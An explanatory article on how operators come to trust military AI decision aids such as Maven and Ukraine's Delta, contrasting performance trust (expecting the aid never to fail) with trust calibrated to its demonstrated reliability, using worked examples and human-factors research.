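# Performance trust and calibrated trust in military decision-support systems

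## Decision aids in military use and the words for trusting them

A military decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that gives a commander, analyst or operator information, an identification or a recommendation, but leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces had such aids before machine learning, including weather models, campaign models and early-warning systems (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, 2024). Newer ones process drone video, satellite images and written intelligence, and staffs use them to decide what to attack. No such system is always right, so its users have to judge how far to rely on it, often within minutes. Acting on a false identification can kill the wrong people, and ignoring a correct one can leave their own troops exposed.

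A decision aid leaves the decision to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without any further human decision. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, adopt a definition of decision support under which a human expert can accept or reject what the algorithm suggests. Probasco and colleagues exclude physical control from decision support, such as steering a missile in the last phase of its flight or controlling a swarm of drones. The same software can fall into either category depending on how people use it, since an image classifier is a decision aid when it marks tanks on an analyst's screen but part of a weapon when it helps guide a missile. The distinction also weakens if the person cannot really reject a recommendation. An officer ordered to approve every recommendation still formally decides, but the software's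 output in effect determines the decision.

### Identifications, pictures and plans

The simplest output of a decision-support system is an identification. Ukraine's forces get identifications from Avengers, a platform that analyses video from drones and fixed cameras and runs inside the video module of Delta, the country's battle-management system. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that Avengers detects 12,000 enemy vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week. The operator sees each identification as a coloured frame over the footage. According to *How software is reshaping war* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, the frame is green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, red for a Russian soldier, and orange where friend and foe are hard to tell apart. Israel's Gospel and Lavender,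 which Kahn and colleagues describe as sources of targeting recommendations in Gaza, are systems of the same kind.

Delta as a whole produces a shared map of the battlefield. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, citing the New York Times, reports that Delta merges drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images. Operators also watch live drone feeds and mark the coordinates of Russian positions by hand, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The map's accuracy depends on these inputs. Delta began in 2014 and 2015 as a digital map on which soldiers recorded Russian positions. TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* recounts that nobody verified the entries well enough, and wrong ones piled up until commanders had trouble telling which of the reported equipment was real. The developers later added about 350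 surveillance cameras, satellite intelligence and reconnaissance results.

Proposed plans are the most ambitious output, and the public evidence for them is thinner. The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to the military-affairs magazine War on the Rocks, the system scans intelligence and operational data and turns what it finds into options for a commander within seconds, while people still select the targets. The same article reports a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action, the military term for alternative plans, in under a minute. Its plans scored 97 percent for viability, while human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. However, the trial lasted only two weeks and the vendor had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand, so the result shows what planning software can do with a problem already prepared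 for it. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*, reported in July that Ukraine has its own planning system, Marichka, but the announcement is not evidence that staffs are using it yet.

Many products fit more than one of these categories, as Probasco and colleagues note, and some also predict events such as vehicle breakdowns or wars. The distinction is still useful to anyone who has to check an output, because each kind needs a different check. A second drone pass may settle whether a frame on the screen contains a tank. An officer checking a map needs to know where each symbol came from and how old it is. A plan cannot be checked against a single right answer. At Nellis, a plan counted as good if it could work within limits such as fuel and the composition of the force, which does not show that it would have succeeded against an enemy.

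### What armed forces use in late 2026

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented American example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. The government owns the platform, and the software company Palantir develops it. Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, users can identify targets, weigh possible responses and follow the results in one interface. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's (2026) *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* said the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. A licence that took effect on 1 October opened Maven to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves.

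Much of this growth came with the war against Iran. Officials say that US forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign, and that it helped them strike 13,000 in 38 days. The first figure averages more than twenty targets an hour. Many people shared that work, so the rate does not show how long anyone had for each target. But Maven also lets fewer people handle more targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. The officials' strike totals do not show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

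Delta had about 50 registered users when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and TechRadar now puts the number at more than 200,000. In August 2025 Ukraine's defence minister authorised it for all levels of the defence forces. According to NV, the time needed to plan and carry out a drone strike has fallen to three to five minutes, which leaves little time to double-check. In *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*, Mukhina (2026) reported in November that Germany is set to become the first NATO member to use the system and will adapt it to its own forces without getting access to Ukraine's combat data.

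General-purpose language models have spread more widely still. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for them, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August the Pentagon announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would join Google's Gemini there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, puts the number of potential users at three million. War on the Rocks mentions their use in document-heavy planning and logistics work. Much of the other use is presumably ordinary office work, and a count of users does not show how often a chatbot's answer is used in a military decision.

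The department has stopped using products from another developer, Anthropic, which had objected to the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal appeals court on 25 September 2026 upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk.

### Reliability, trust, trustworthiness and reliance

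*Reliability* is the share of cases in which a system gives the right output for a stated task under stated conditions. A reliability figure means little without that task and those conditions. In October 2025, Ukraine's defence minister said that Delta's automatic detection found 70 percent of Russian hardware, in 2.2 seconds on average, while detection at night was still in development (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit*, 2025). An officer working at night therefore could not rely on the 70 percent figure.

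That figure also doesn't cover both of the errors a detector can make, which are a *miss* (failing to report something that is there) and a *false alarm* (reporting something that isn't). If the software detects 70 percent of the vehicles in view, it misses 30 percent, but a user also needs a separate figure for how many of its frames enclose a tractor or a decoy. With language models, even the task is often unclear. Probasco and colleagues criticise early products that offered help with everything from identifying enemy units to sending commands to a vehicle, because users will try such a system on tasks for which nobody has tested it.

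*Trust* is a person's attitude that a system will help them achieve their goal in an uncertain and risky situation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes trust as an attitude, and says its influences include emotion, personality, past experience and the situation. A person's trust in a system can therefore change without any change to the software.

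A system's *trustworthiness* consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, chiefly reliability, but also others such as robustness and transparency. CSET observes that defence research has put more effort into building these properties than into studying the people who are supposed to respond to them. Users may not notice when the software improves, and a polished interface can lead them to trust it more than they should.

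*Reliance* is the act of following a system's output or leaving a task to it. A person's reliance on a system can be higher or lower than their trust in it. Suppose an officer in a command post gets an alert about hostile vehicles behind a tree line. She does not trust the software because it flagged farm tractors twice in the past week. She follows the alert anyway, relying on it completely, because redirecting a drone to check would take ten minutes and the vehicles could open fire in four. In another post, a colleague thinks highly of the software but relies on it less than she does, because a second analyst must confirm every target. Neither person's level of trust shows how reliable the software is, since the two tractors could be two errors in ten alerts or two in a thousand.

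Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with a log of accepted recommendations, but they cannot safely infer one from the other.

### Right and wrong advice, followed or rejected

Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the person follows or rejects it. If a detector gives no alert, this counts as advice too, equivalent to "nothing there".

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
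|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Right advice followed: the aid has helped, or has confirmed what the person already thought | Right advice rejected: *disuse*, *algorithm aversion* |
| **The advice is wrong** | Wrong advice followed: *misuse*, *automation bias* | Wrong advice rejected: the person has caught the error |

The terms *misuse* and *disuse* come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). *Misuse* is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, and *disuse* is relying on it less. Both describe a pattern of reliance over many cases, so one bad outcome proves neither. An operator might have an aid that is right in 90 cases out of 100, when he would be right in 70 without it and can't tell its good advice from its bad. If he follows the aid every time, he will follow wrong advice ten times and still do better than on his own judgement.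 Those ten cases belong in the lower left cell of the table, but they aren't evidence of misuse. It would be misuse if he kept following the aid every time in fog, where it was right only half the time and he would do better on his own.

*Automation bias* is narrower. It means making an error by relying on a system's output instead of a check that one could have made. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The officer who has four minutes when the drone would take ten is a poor example of this bias, even if the vehicles turn out to be tractors, because the officer has no time for the check.

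*Algorithm aversion* is the rejection of a system's correct advice, often after the person has seen the system err. It can persist even when the person has evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternatives. Kahn and colleagues give an example of correct advice being rejected. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

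International texts on military AI focus mostly on the lower left cell. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that this focus arises partly because the errors AI systems now make tend to look plausible, and partly because people tend to judge harmful action more severely than harmful inaction. They argue that aversion can do just as much damage.

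The table records outcomes but not how the operator reached them. When an alert is right, an operator who checks it before accepting it is counted in the same cell as one who accepts it unread. The second operator's habit is called *complacency* if it means checking less often than the system's failure rate and the stakes warrant, and it affects the results only when the advice is wrong.

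## Trusting a system because it is expected not to fail

*Performance trust* is trust that rests on the expectation that a system will not fail. Suppose two officers trust the same decision aid equally. One expects it to be right in about nine cases out of ten, which is better than anything else in the command post. The other has performance trust, because she trusts the aid for a given task on the expectation that it will be right every time. If she stops expecting that, she loses her reason for trusting it. She may find another reason, such as a good record over several months, but her trust would no longer be performance trust.

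The term "performance trust" is not settled, and writers on military AI divide up trust in several ways. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, names five "trust points", none of which involves expecting perfection: what a force uses AI for, the data, how the system processes it, the outputs, and the organisation around the system.

"Performance" also has another meaning in research on trust. *Trust in automation*, a widely used review by Lee and See, gives three grounds on which people trust a machine: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (what it is for). An operator who has learned that a detector finds 70 percent of vehicles by day, and trusts it to do just that, trusts it on the ground of performance without expecting it to be perfect. Conversely, someone who has never seen a system at work may have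 performance trust on the ground of process, expecting the system never to fail because its mathematics sounds rigorous.

### The perfect automation schema

The closest concept in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, is the *perfect automation schema*. A schema is a set of expectations that a person brings to a new situation. This one combines the belief that machines perform almost perfectly (high expectations) with the belief that a machine either works or is broken, so one that errs is no longer worth using (all-or-none thinking). The idea came from experiments that Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues ran with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, partly for the US Army.

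*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a procedure in which students saw about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half the slides contained one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. The students had to say whether a soldier was there, and a program called a contrast detector also judged each slide.

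In one version, the students gave their own answer first and then saw the detector's. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whose answers would count on ten randomly picked slides and earned a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct one. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81 percent chose their own answers, a form of disuse that earned them fewer coupons.

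The results differed, however, when students saw the detector's classification before they answered. In this version, they knew that the detector was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on their group. They erred more often by accepting a wrong classification than by rejecting a correct one. On a measure where 0 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means guessing, their error was 0.27 on slides the detector had classified wrongly and 0.13 on slides it had classified correctly. The same pattern held at all three levels of reliability.

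In 2002 Dzindolet's group published three experiments, with nearly 275 students, that compared an automated aid with a human one. In questionnaires the students favoured the automated aid, but during the task they were more likely to underuse it than the human aid. The researchers attributed this discrepancy to a "perfect automation schema", in which people expect a machine to be almost perfect and so give its errors more weight than a person's. That explanation fits the results, but the researchers inferred the schema from the students' behaviour and did not measure it separately.

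*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies that followed trust over time. Students with little experience of the aid at first considered it trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. Students who got an explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

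Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) later measured the schema directly in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, using a questionnaire with separate scales for high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or is broken. In two studies, participants completed the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported how much they trusted them. Scores on the two scales were only weakly related. Participants who scored higher on all-or-none thinking tended to lose more trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations were not associated with a larger loss. Merritt and colleagues concluded that all-or-none thinking might be the better measure of the schema, and that the two beliefs might be entirely separate.

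Researchers still disagree about how to word the second belief. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes the schema as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure. This wording is closer to the behaviour the schema is supposed to explain, so it is less surprising if people's answers to a questionnaire about forgiving machines predict whether they forgive them.

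### An attitude with two states

The expectation that a system will never fail helps explain the result of the 2015 study. A single error refutes that expectation, however many right answers came before, whereas an expectation of 95 percent reliability allows for one error in every twenty cases on average. But a person who sees the error could lower her estimate from 100 percent to 95 and keep using the system. She will drop it only if she also believes that a machine that errs is broken, and in the study this belief was associated with the loss of trust.

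A person who holds both beliefs sees no reason to check the system before its first visible failure, because a check could only confirm what she already expects, and no reason to use it afterward. In Lee and See's terms, she goes from overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, to distrust, where it falls short. The system's actual reliability, which lies somewhere between the two, does not affect her trust in either state.

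When an operator stops trusting an aid depends largely on luck. If the aid is right in 95 percent of cases and its errors are independent of one another, the chance of ten right answers in a row is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 percent, and the chance of fifty in a row is about 8 percent. One operator may therefore meet the first error on the third alert and another on the sixtieth, and for much of the same shift the first will distrust software that the second still trusts. The operator also has to notice the error. Someone who never checks the aid because they expect it not to fail will discover few of its mistakes, so the expectation persists.

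The switch can lead to many more errors. Suppose again that an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and that an operator would be right in 70 without it. If he follows the aid until its first error, in the tenth case, and then works alone, he can expect to get about 72 of 100 cases right. If he keeps following it after the error, he can expect to get about 90 right.

An operator might do better still by weighing the aid's answer against his own and deferring to it where he is unsure. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 93 percent of the time and compared their results with seven statistical models of how two judges could combine their answers. They started from the premise that operators often do worse than an ideal combination would allow. Performance trust leaves no room for such weighing, because the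 operator accepts the aid's answers without question while he believes it infallible and ignores them once he decides it is broken.

The experiments support the second half of this account better than the first. Students came to distrust reliable aids after seeing them err, and most turned down a detector that had outperformed them. But distrust of machines was not their only reason. In one experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, only 23 percent of the students justified their choice by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. The effect of an explanation is also hard to reconcile with a strict two-state account, because someone who believes that any machine that errs is broken should not trust it more after learning why it errs.

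Evidence of unchecked reliance before the first failure is weaker. On the slides that the detector judged wrongly, a student who copied every verdict would have had an error rate of 1. The actual rate was 0.27, so students often overruled the detector. But they knew from early on that it was imperfect, so the experiment could not show how people treat a machine they believe to be infallible. The participants in these studies were also students who faced no real threat and had only a coupon at stake.

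Outside the laboratory, reliance is rarely all or nothing. Lee and See treat it as a choice between engaging and disengaging a machine, but they say this is to simplify the discussion, since automation often has many modes and reliance is often a matter of degree. People also don't always switch after a failure. In a simulated juice factory that Dzindolet and colleagues cite, operators rarely changed what they had left to the machine, even when it failed. The two states are best taken as the extreme form of a tendency that is stronger in some people than in others.

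### Where near perfection is a fair demand

There are reasons to hold machines to a higher standard than people, so performance trust is not simply a mistake about statistics. Balis and O'Neill write that where human life is at stake, people will always set higher standards for technology than for error-prone humans. They give the example of self-driving cars, which the public is slow to accept even if they are likely to be safer than human drivers. Unlike a careless analyst, a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it. A commander who has to answer for a strike may also reasonably want a machine to do more than err somewhat less often than a tired officer.

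Some military equipment also has to work the first time, because its user has no chance to check or correct it. The National Security Commission on AI, a body set up by the US Congress, asked in a draft report "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" War on the Rocks traces the question to the beginning of instrument flying. A pilot in cloud cannot check the instruments by looking out of the window, and so has good reason to demand instruments that almost never fail.

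In its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), the Defence Ethics Committee of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces holds that some tools must give commanders and combatants "very reliable results". The committee does not ask for perfection, and it wants the requirements for each tool to be proportionate to the expected benefits and the risks to be avoided. It also wants forces to test and approve each system for clearly defined uses.

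Strict safety requirements have drawbacks, because doing without a system can also be dangerous or wasteful. Balis and O'Neill observe that no one can eliminate mistakes in missile defence, but that in most cases the risk of responding late or not at all may exceed the risk of an occasional accident. They also mention that NASA made little use of its early Mars rovers' autonomous functions for fear of a failure, and instead had large teams of engineers direct the rovers closely. This may have been sensible for vehicles that nobody could go and repair, but a headquarters under attack cannot always be as cautious.

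### Parachutes and target recommendations

Soldiers may demand near perfection from some equipment, and parachutes are perhaps the clearest example. When the French Army introduced machines for packing parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence. According to Balis and O'Neill, requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute chosen at random from those it had packed helped. The machines did not use AI. The account comes from an interview with a retired French colonel, François Villiaumey, and includes no figures on how confidence fell or recovered.

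The jump is a weak test of the machine, because a machine that packed one parachute in a hundred wrongly would pass it 99 times out of 100. But the supervisor knows the machine better than the paratroopers do, and the jump gives him every reason to keep all the parachutes in order. His parachute is chosen at random, so he cannot prepare a safe one for himself. Balis and O'Neill use the term "transitive trust" for the way trust in a person carries over to the machine that the person answers for. Even here, the soldiers wanted to see that someone who understood the machine would stake his life on it, not just to expect that it would never fail.

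The supervisor of a targeting system cannot offer the same assurance. If the software mistakes a family's car for a military vehicle, the people in the car bear the consequences, and no random draw can put the developer in their place. The developer could lose a contract or a career, which is a real but much weaker incentive. Balis and O'Neill point out that trust based on knowing the developers also weakens once a system spreads beyond the few people who know them.

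The tasks also differ. A packing machine folds the same kind of parachute in the same way every day, and a jumper knows within seconds whether the parachute has worked. An army can repeat the test as often as it likes. A target detector must cope with new terrain, weather and camouflage, and with an enemy who is trying to deceive it. After a strike, there may be nobody on the ground to find out what the target was. These differences make it far harder for a detector to honestly earn a reputation for near perfection, even apart from the limits on what any test can prove.

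A detector used as a decision aid does not need to be as close to perfect as a parachute. A jumper cannot reject a badly packed canopy before it fails. He relies on a reserve parachute, which armies issue because even well-packed parachutes sometimes do not open. An operator receives the detector's recommendation before anything irreversible happens, and if she has time to send a drone for a second look, she may catch a wrong identification before it leads to a strike. If she has no time, or if her superiors expect her to approve whatever appears on the screen, the recommendation becomes much more like a parachute, and it is much more reasonable to demand near perfection.

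A commander who would trust planning software only if it never failed could not say which of its past plans should count as failures, because a plan's outcome does not settle whether the plan was right. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, since operators can in principle verify its answers and retrain it if they are wrong. But he notes that a plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation.

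## Trusting a system in proportion to its demonstrated reliability

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the reliability a system has demonstrated in the conditions at hand. An officer with calibrated trust in a detector expects it to make mistakes about as often as it has in similar terrain, light and weather, so a single mistake is no reason for her to stop using it. She revises her trust when the detector makes mistakes more or less often than she expected, or when the conditions change.

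The concept comes from research on people who supervise automated machinery. From 1975 on, the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might affect how people deal with machines much as it affects how they deal with one another. In their 2004 review, Lee and See credit Bonnie Muir's 1987 work and a 1994 study by Lee and Neville Moray with the idea that trust should match what a machine can do. Marvin Cohen and two colleagues contributed the idea of resolution in 1998. Lee and See combined these ideas and added that overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse.

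If trust should match a system's demonstrated reliability, more trust is not necessarily better. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust. It excludes studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how capable the system was.

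Trust can also match reliability by coincidence. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that trust counts as calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. An analyst who trusts a detector because he likes its interface may happen to trust it exactly as much as its record justifies. But if an update doubles the error rate without changing the interface, his trust will stay the same.

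### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Calibration* is the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Suppose an aid that labels radar tracks as drones or birds has been right on 80 tracks out of 100. An air-defence operator's trust in it is well calibrated if she expects it to be right on about 80 of the next 100. She overtrusts it if she expects 95 and distrusts it if she expects 50.

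*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust follows differences in reliability between conditions, functions or moments. The same aid might be right on 95 percent of tracks in clear weather, 80 percent in rain and 55 percent in a storm. An operator who expects 85, 80 and 75 percent has noticed that weather matters, but her expectations vary by only 10 points while the aid's reliability varies by 40. Lee and See use "resolution" more narrowly, for how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. They use *specificity* for how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment.

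Functional specificity matters when one piece of software does several jobs. An intelligence section might use a language model to translate intercepted messages and also to estimate an enemy unit's strength from them. If the translations are good and the estimates poor, an analyst with high functional specificity accepts the translations and estimates the unit's strength herself. An analyst with low functional specificity trusts both to the same degree. Platforms that combine identifications, maps and recommendations in a single interface may encourage this.

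Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in a system's reliability. A map of friendly positions that relies on satellite navigation may be accurate for weeks, until the enemy starts jamming the signal. An officer whose trust has high temporal specificity doubts the map's symbols during the jamming and trusts them again when it stops. With low temporal specificity, he keeps the good opinion he has formed over the past month, which is right about the map in general but dangerous while the signal is jammed.

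High resolution has two practical limits. First, the person needs some sign that reliability has changed, and a new type of decoy, unlike darkness, may give none. Second, there is less evidence for each set of conditions as the conditions get narrower. A unit that has checked 300 identifications has a fair idea of the overall error rate. If it divides them by day and night, three kinds of terrain and five types of vehicle, it has 30 groups with an average of ten cases each, which is too few to give a good estimate of the aid's reliability in each group.

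### An aid that works better by day

An aid identifies vehicles in drone video. It is right in 90 percent of cases by day and 60 percent at night, and 70 percent of all cases occur by day. The operator, working alone, is right in 75 percent of cases at any hour. For simplicity, we assume that all errors are equally serious and that the time of day is the operator's only clue to whether the aid is right.

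If he always follows the aid, he is right in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81 percent of cases. If he follows it by day and uses his own judgement at night, he is right in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 85.5 percent. If he has performance trust and drops the aid for good after its first error at night, he is right in only 75 percent of cases from then on. The aid errs at night in 12 percent of all cases, so its first night error comes on average at about the eighth case.

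Suppose he has read in a trial report that the aid is right 81 percent of the time and trusts it accordingly. Across all cases his trust is calibrated, because the aid errs exactly as often as he expects. But his trust lacks resolution, because it is the same by day and by night. At night it is 21 points too high. Since 81 is more than 75, he follows the aid then too, and gets 4.5 more cases in every 100 wrong than he needs to. By day his trust is nine points too low, but this causes no extra errors because he follows the aid anyway.

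An average also holds only for the mix of cases that produced it. If half the cases came at night, always following the aid would be no better than working alone. If the unit shifted to 70 percent night cases, always following the aid would give 69 percent. The software would be unchanged, and an operator who knew only the 81 percent average would have no warning of the drop.

His trust doesn't have to match the aid's accuracy exactly for him to get the best result, though. If he believed that the aid was right 80 percent of the time by day and 70 percent at night, he would be off by ten points both times but would still follow it by day and ignore it at night. His choice depends on whether his trust in the aid is above or below his own accuracy in each condition. If a false alarm did much more harm than a miss, or the reverse, the threshold for acting on the advice would be different.

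### A model's confidence and its user's trust

Engineers also use "calibration" in another sense. Many models attach a confidence to each output, such as 90 percent for "tank". A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 90 percent of the outputs it marks 90 percent are correct, and likewise at other levels. Unlike calibrated trust, which is a property of a person's attitude, this is a property of the software. Pfaff means this kind of calibration when he lists it with data quality and validation among the grounds for trusting targeting or logistics software.

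A system's confidence can be calibrated when its user's trust is not, and vice versa. If a detector assigns 90 percent confidence to 200 identifications and 180 of them are right, its confidence at that level is calibrated, but an analyst who treats every one of them as fact overtrusts it. Another detector might assign 99 percent confidence to every identification and be right only 80 percent of the time. Its confidence is badly calibrated, but an analyst who has tracked its results and treats each identification as 80 percent likely to be right has calibrated trust.

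Confidence figures can lack resolution too. In the day-and-night example, a model that assigned 81 percent confidence to every identification would be calibrated but would not help the operator at night. A model that assigned 90 percent to its daytime answers and 60 percent to its night answers would be equally well calibrated, and its figures would let him decide when to rely on it, if he sees and believes them.

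### How researchers measure calibration

To measure calibration, researchers need to know how reliable a system is and how much people trust it. They usually set the reliability themselves. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, participants worked with systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Most researchers measure trust by combining questionnaires with observations of behaviour.

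Researchers most often test calibration by comparing trust ratings. They call trust calibrated if people rate a highly reliable system as more trustworthy than a less reliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this shows people can tell the two systems apart, but not that they trust either one to the right degree. An operator who trusted the vehicle aid at 98 percent by day and 90 percent at night would pass this test, even though his trust at night would be 30 points higher than the aid's actual reliability.

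Correlating trust with changing reliability has a similar weakness. Merritt and colleagues, who measured this correlation in a baggage-screening task and called it "trust sensitivity", warned that a person with high sensitivity might still react too strongly or too weakly to a change. Correlations also hide a constant error. If someone expects 70, 80 and 90 percent reliability from systems that achieve 50, 60 and 70, their expectations correlate perfectly with actual reliability but are always 20 points too high.

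Other researchers compare what people do with what they should have done. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image by hand or leave it to an aid. They got credit for both speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out the best number of images to leave to the aid. Delegating 18, for instance, counted as too much trust and delegating 10 as too little. Unlike the other two methods, this one shows the direction of the error, which a trainer would need to know. But it infers trust from behaviour, and a participant may have delegated 18 images simply to save effort.

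Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers with a behavioural measure of this kind. Many of the 96 papers used military tasks such as image screening and mission planning, but none of the studies took place in the field and only a few tested experts.

### Why agreement is a poor substitute

A headquarters can more easily measure how its staff use a decision aid by the share of recommendations they accept, but the vehicle aid shows how misleading this share can be. Suppose that each case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is hostile, and that the operator's errors are independent of the aid's both by day and at night.

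| What the operator does | Answers that agree with the aid | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 81% |
| Follows it by day only | 86.5% | 85.5% |
| Follows it at night only | 79% | 70.5% |
| Never follows it | 65.5% | 75% |

The operator with the best results does not have the highest rate of agreement with the aid. The operator who follows the aid at the wrong time agrees with it more often than the operator who ignores it, but gets worse results. Even an operator who never looks at the screen agrees with the aid in about two cases out of three, because both are usually right and so usually give the same answer.

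Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same criticism of research that relies on agreement. People can score well with an accurate system by merely complying with all its advice. Raees and Papangelis therefore excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, leaving 22. Those studies separate over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, from under-reliance, the rejection of right advice. In the example, the aid gives 19 wrong answers in 100 cases, and an operator who always follows it accepts all 19. An operator who follows it only by day ends up with the same wrong answer in 10 of those cases, but also departs from the aid in 4.5 of the 81 cases in which it was right.

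Such counts are more informative when researchers know what a person thought before seeing the advice, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the person accepted the recommendation or had already reached the same conclusion. Twenty of the 22 studies had people decide in several steps. However, most participants were novices, so the figures provide little evidence about trained analysts.

Raees and Papangelis also adopt a demanding standard, under which people rely on AI appropriately only if they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice. This requires resolution down to the single case. By day, the vehicle operator cannot tell which one answer in ten is wrong, so the best he can do is follow them all. A count of over-reliance would still include seven errors by him in every 100 cases. Calibrated trust requires only that his expectations match the aid's record in conditions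 he can recognise.

### Matching an attitude to a percentage

It is not obvious that trust can match reliability, because the two are often measured on different scales. Reliability is a percentage, while trust is often a rating on a seven-point scale, and the questionnaire doesn't define whether a five corresponds to 70 percent or 90. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as the diagonal of a graph, with a system's capability on one axis and a person's trust on the other, but the diagonal represents equality only if both axes use the same unit.

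Trust may not fall on a single scale. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, recommends studying distrust separately because some evidence suggests it is a related but distinct attitude, not just low trust. The report also mentions studies in which people's trust fell into two clusters after highly reliable automation failed, so an average rating would describe almost nobody in the group. Differences in people's general readiness to trust did not explain the clusters well. The clusters would also be expected if some people treat a machine that errs as broken and others do not.

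One remedy is to ask users how many of the aid's next hundred identifications they expect to be right. Their answer can be compared directly with the aid's record. However, it measures a belief, and in Lee and See's account trust is an attitude based on beliefs but distinct from them. An officer may believe that an aid is right nine times out of ten and still feel uneasy about using it.

Researchers can also measure trust by offering people a choice, as Dzindolet's group did when it let students decide whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them coupons. Someone who picks the aid's answers when something is at stake presumably trusts the aid more than themselves. But the choice measures trust in the aid only relative to self-confidence. An operator who is right in 75 percent of cases but believes he is right in 95 percent will turn down a good aid even if he judges its reliability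 correctly.

Given this objection, researchers can't conclude from a questionnaire that an officer's trust is four points too high, but they can still find out whether her trust falls when reliability falls and whether she follows the aid in the conditions where it outperforms her. In the vehicle example, those two facts were enough to raise the result from 81 to 85.5 percent.

### Systems that do more than identify

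Erin Chiou and John D. Lee, the co-author of the 2004 review, have since questioned how much calibration achieves. In a passage quoted by the National Academies, they point out that studies disagree about whether calibrated trust improves performance, and that it makes no difference when the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail in the same cases. Resolution is useful only where the person has a better alternative to the machine. In the vehicle example, if the operator's own accuracy also fell to 60 percent at night, following the aid only by day would give him 81 percent, the same as always following it.

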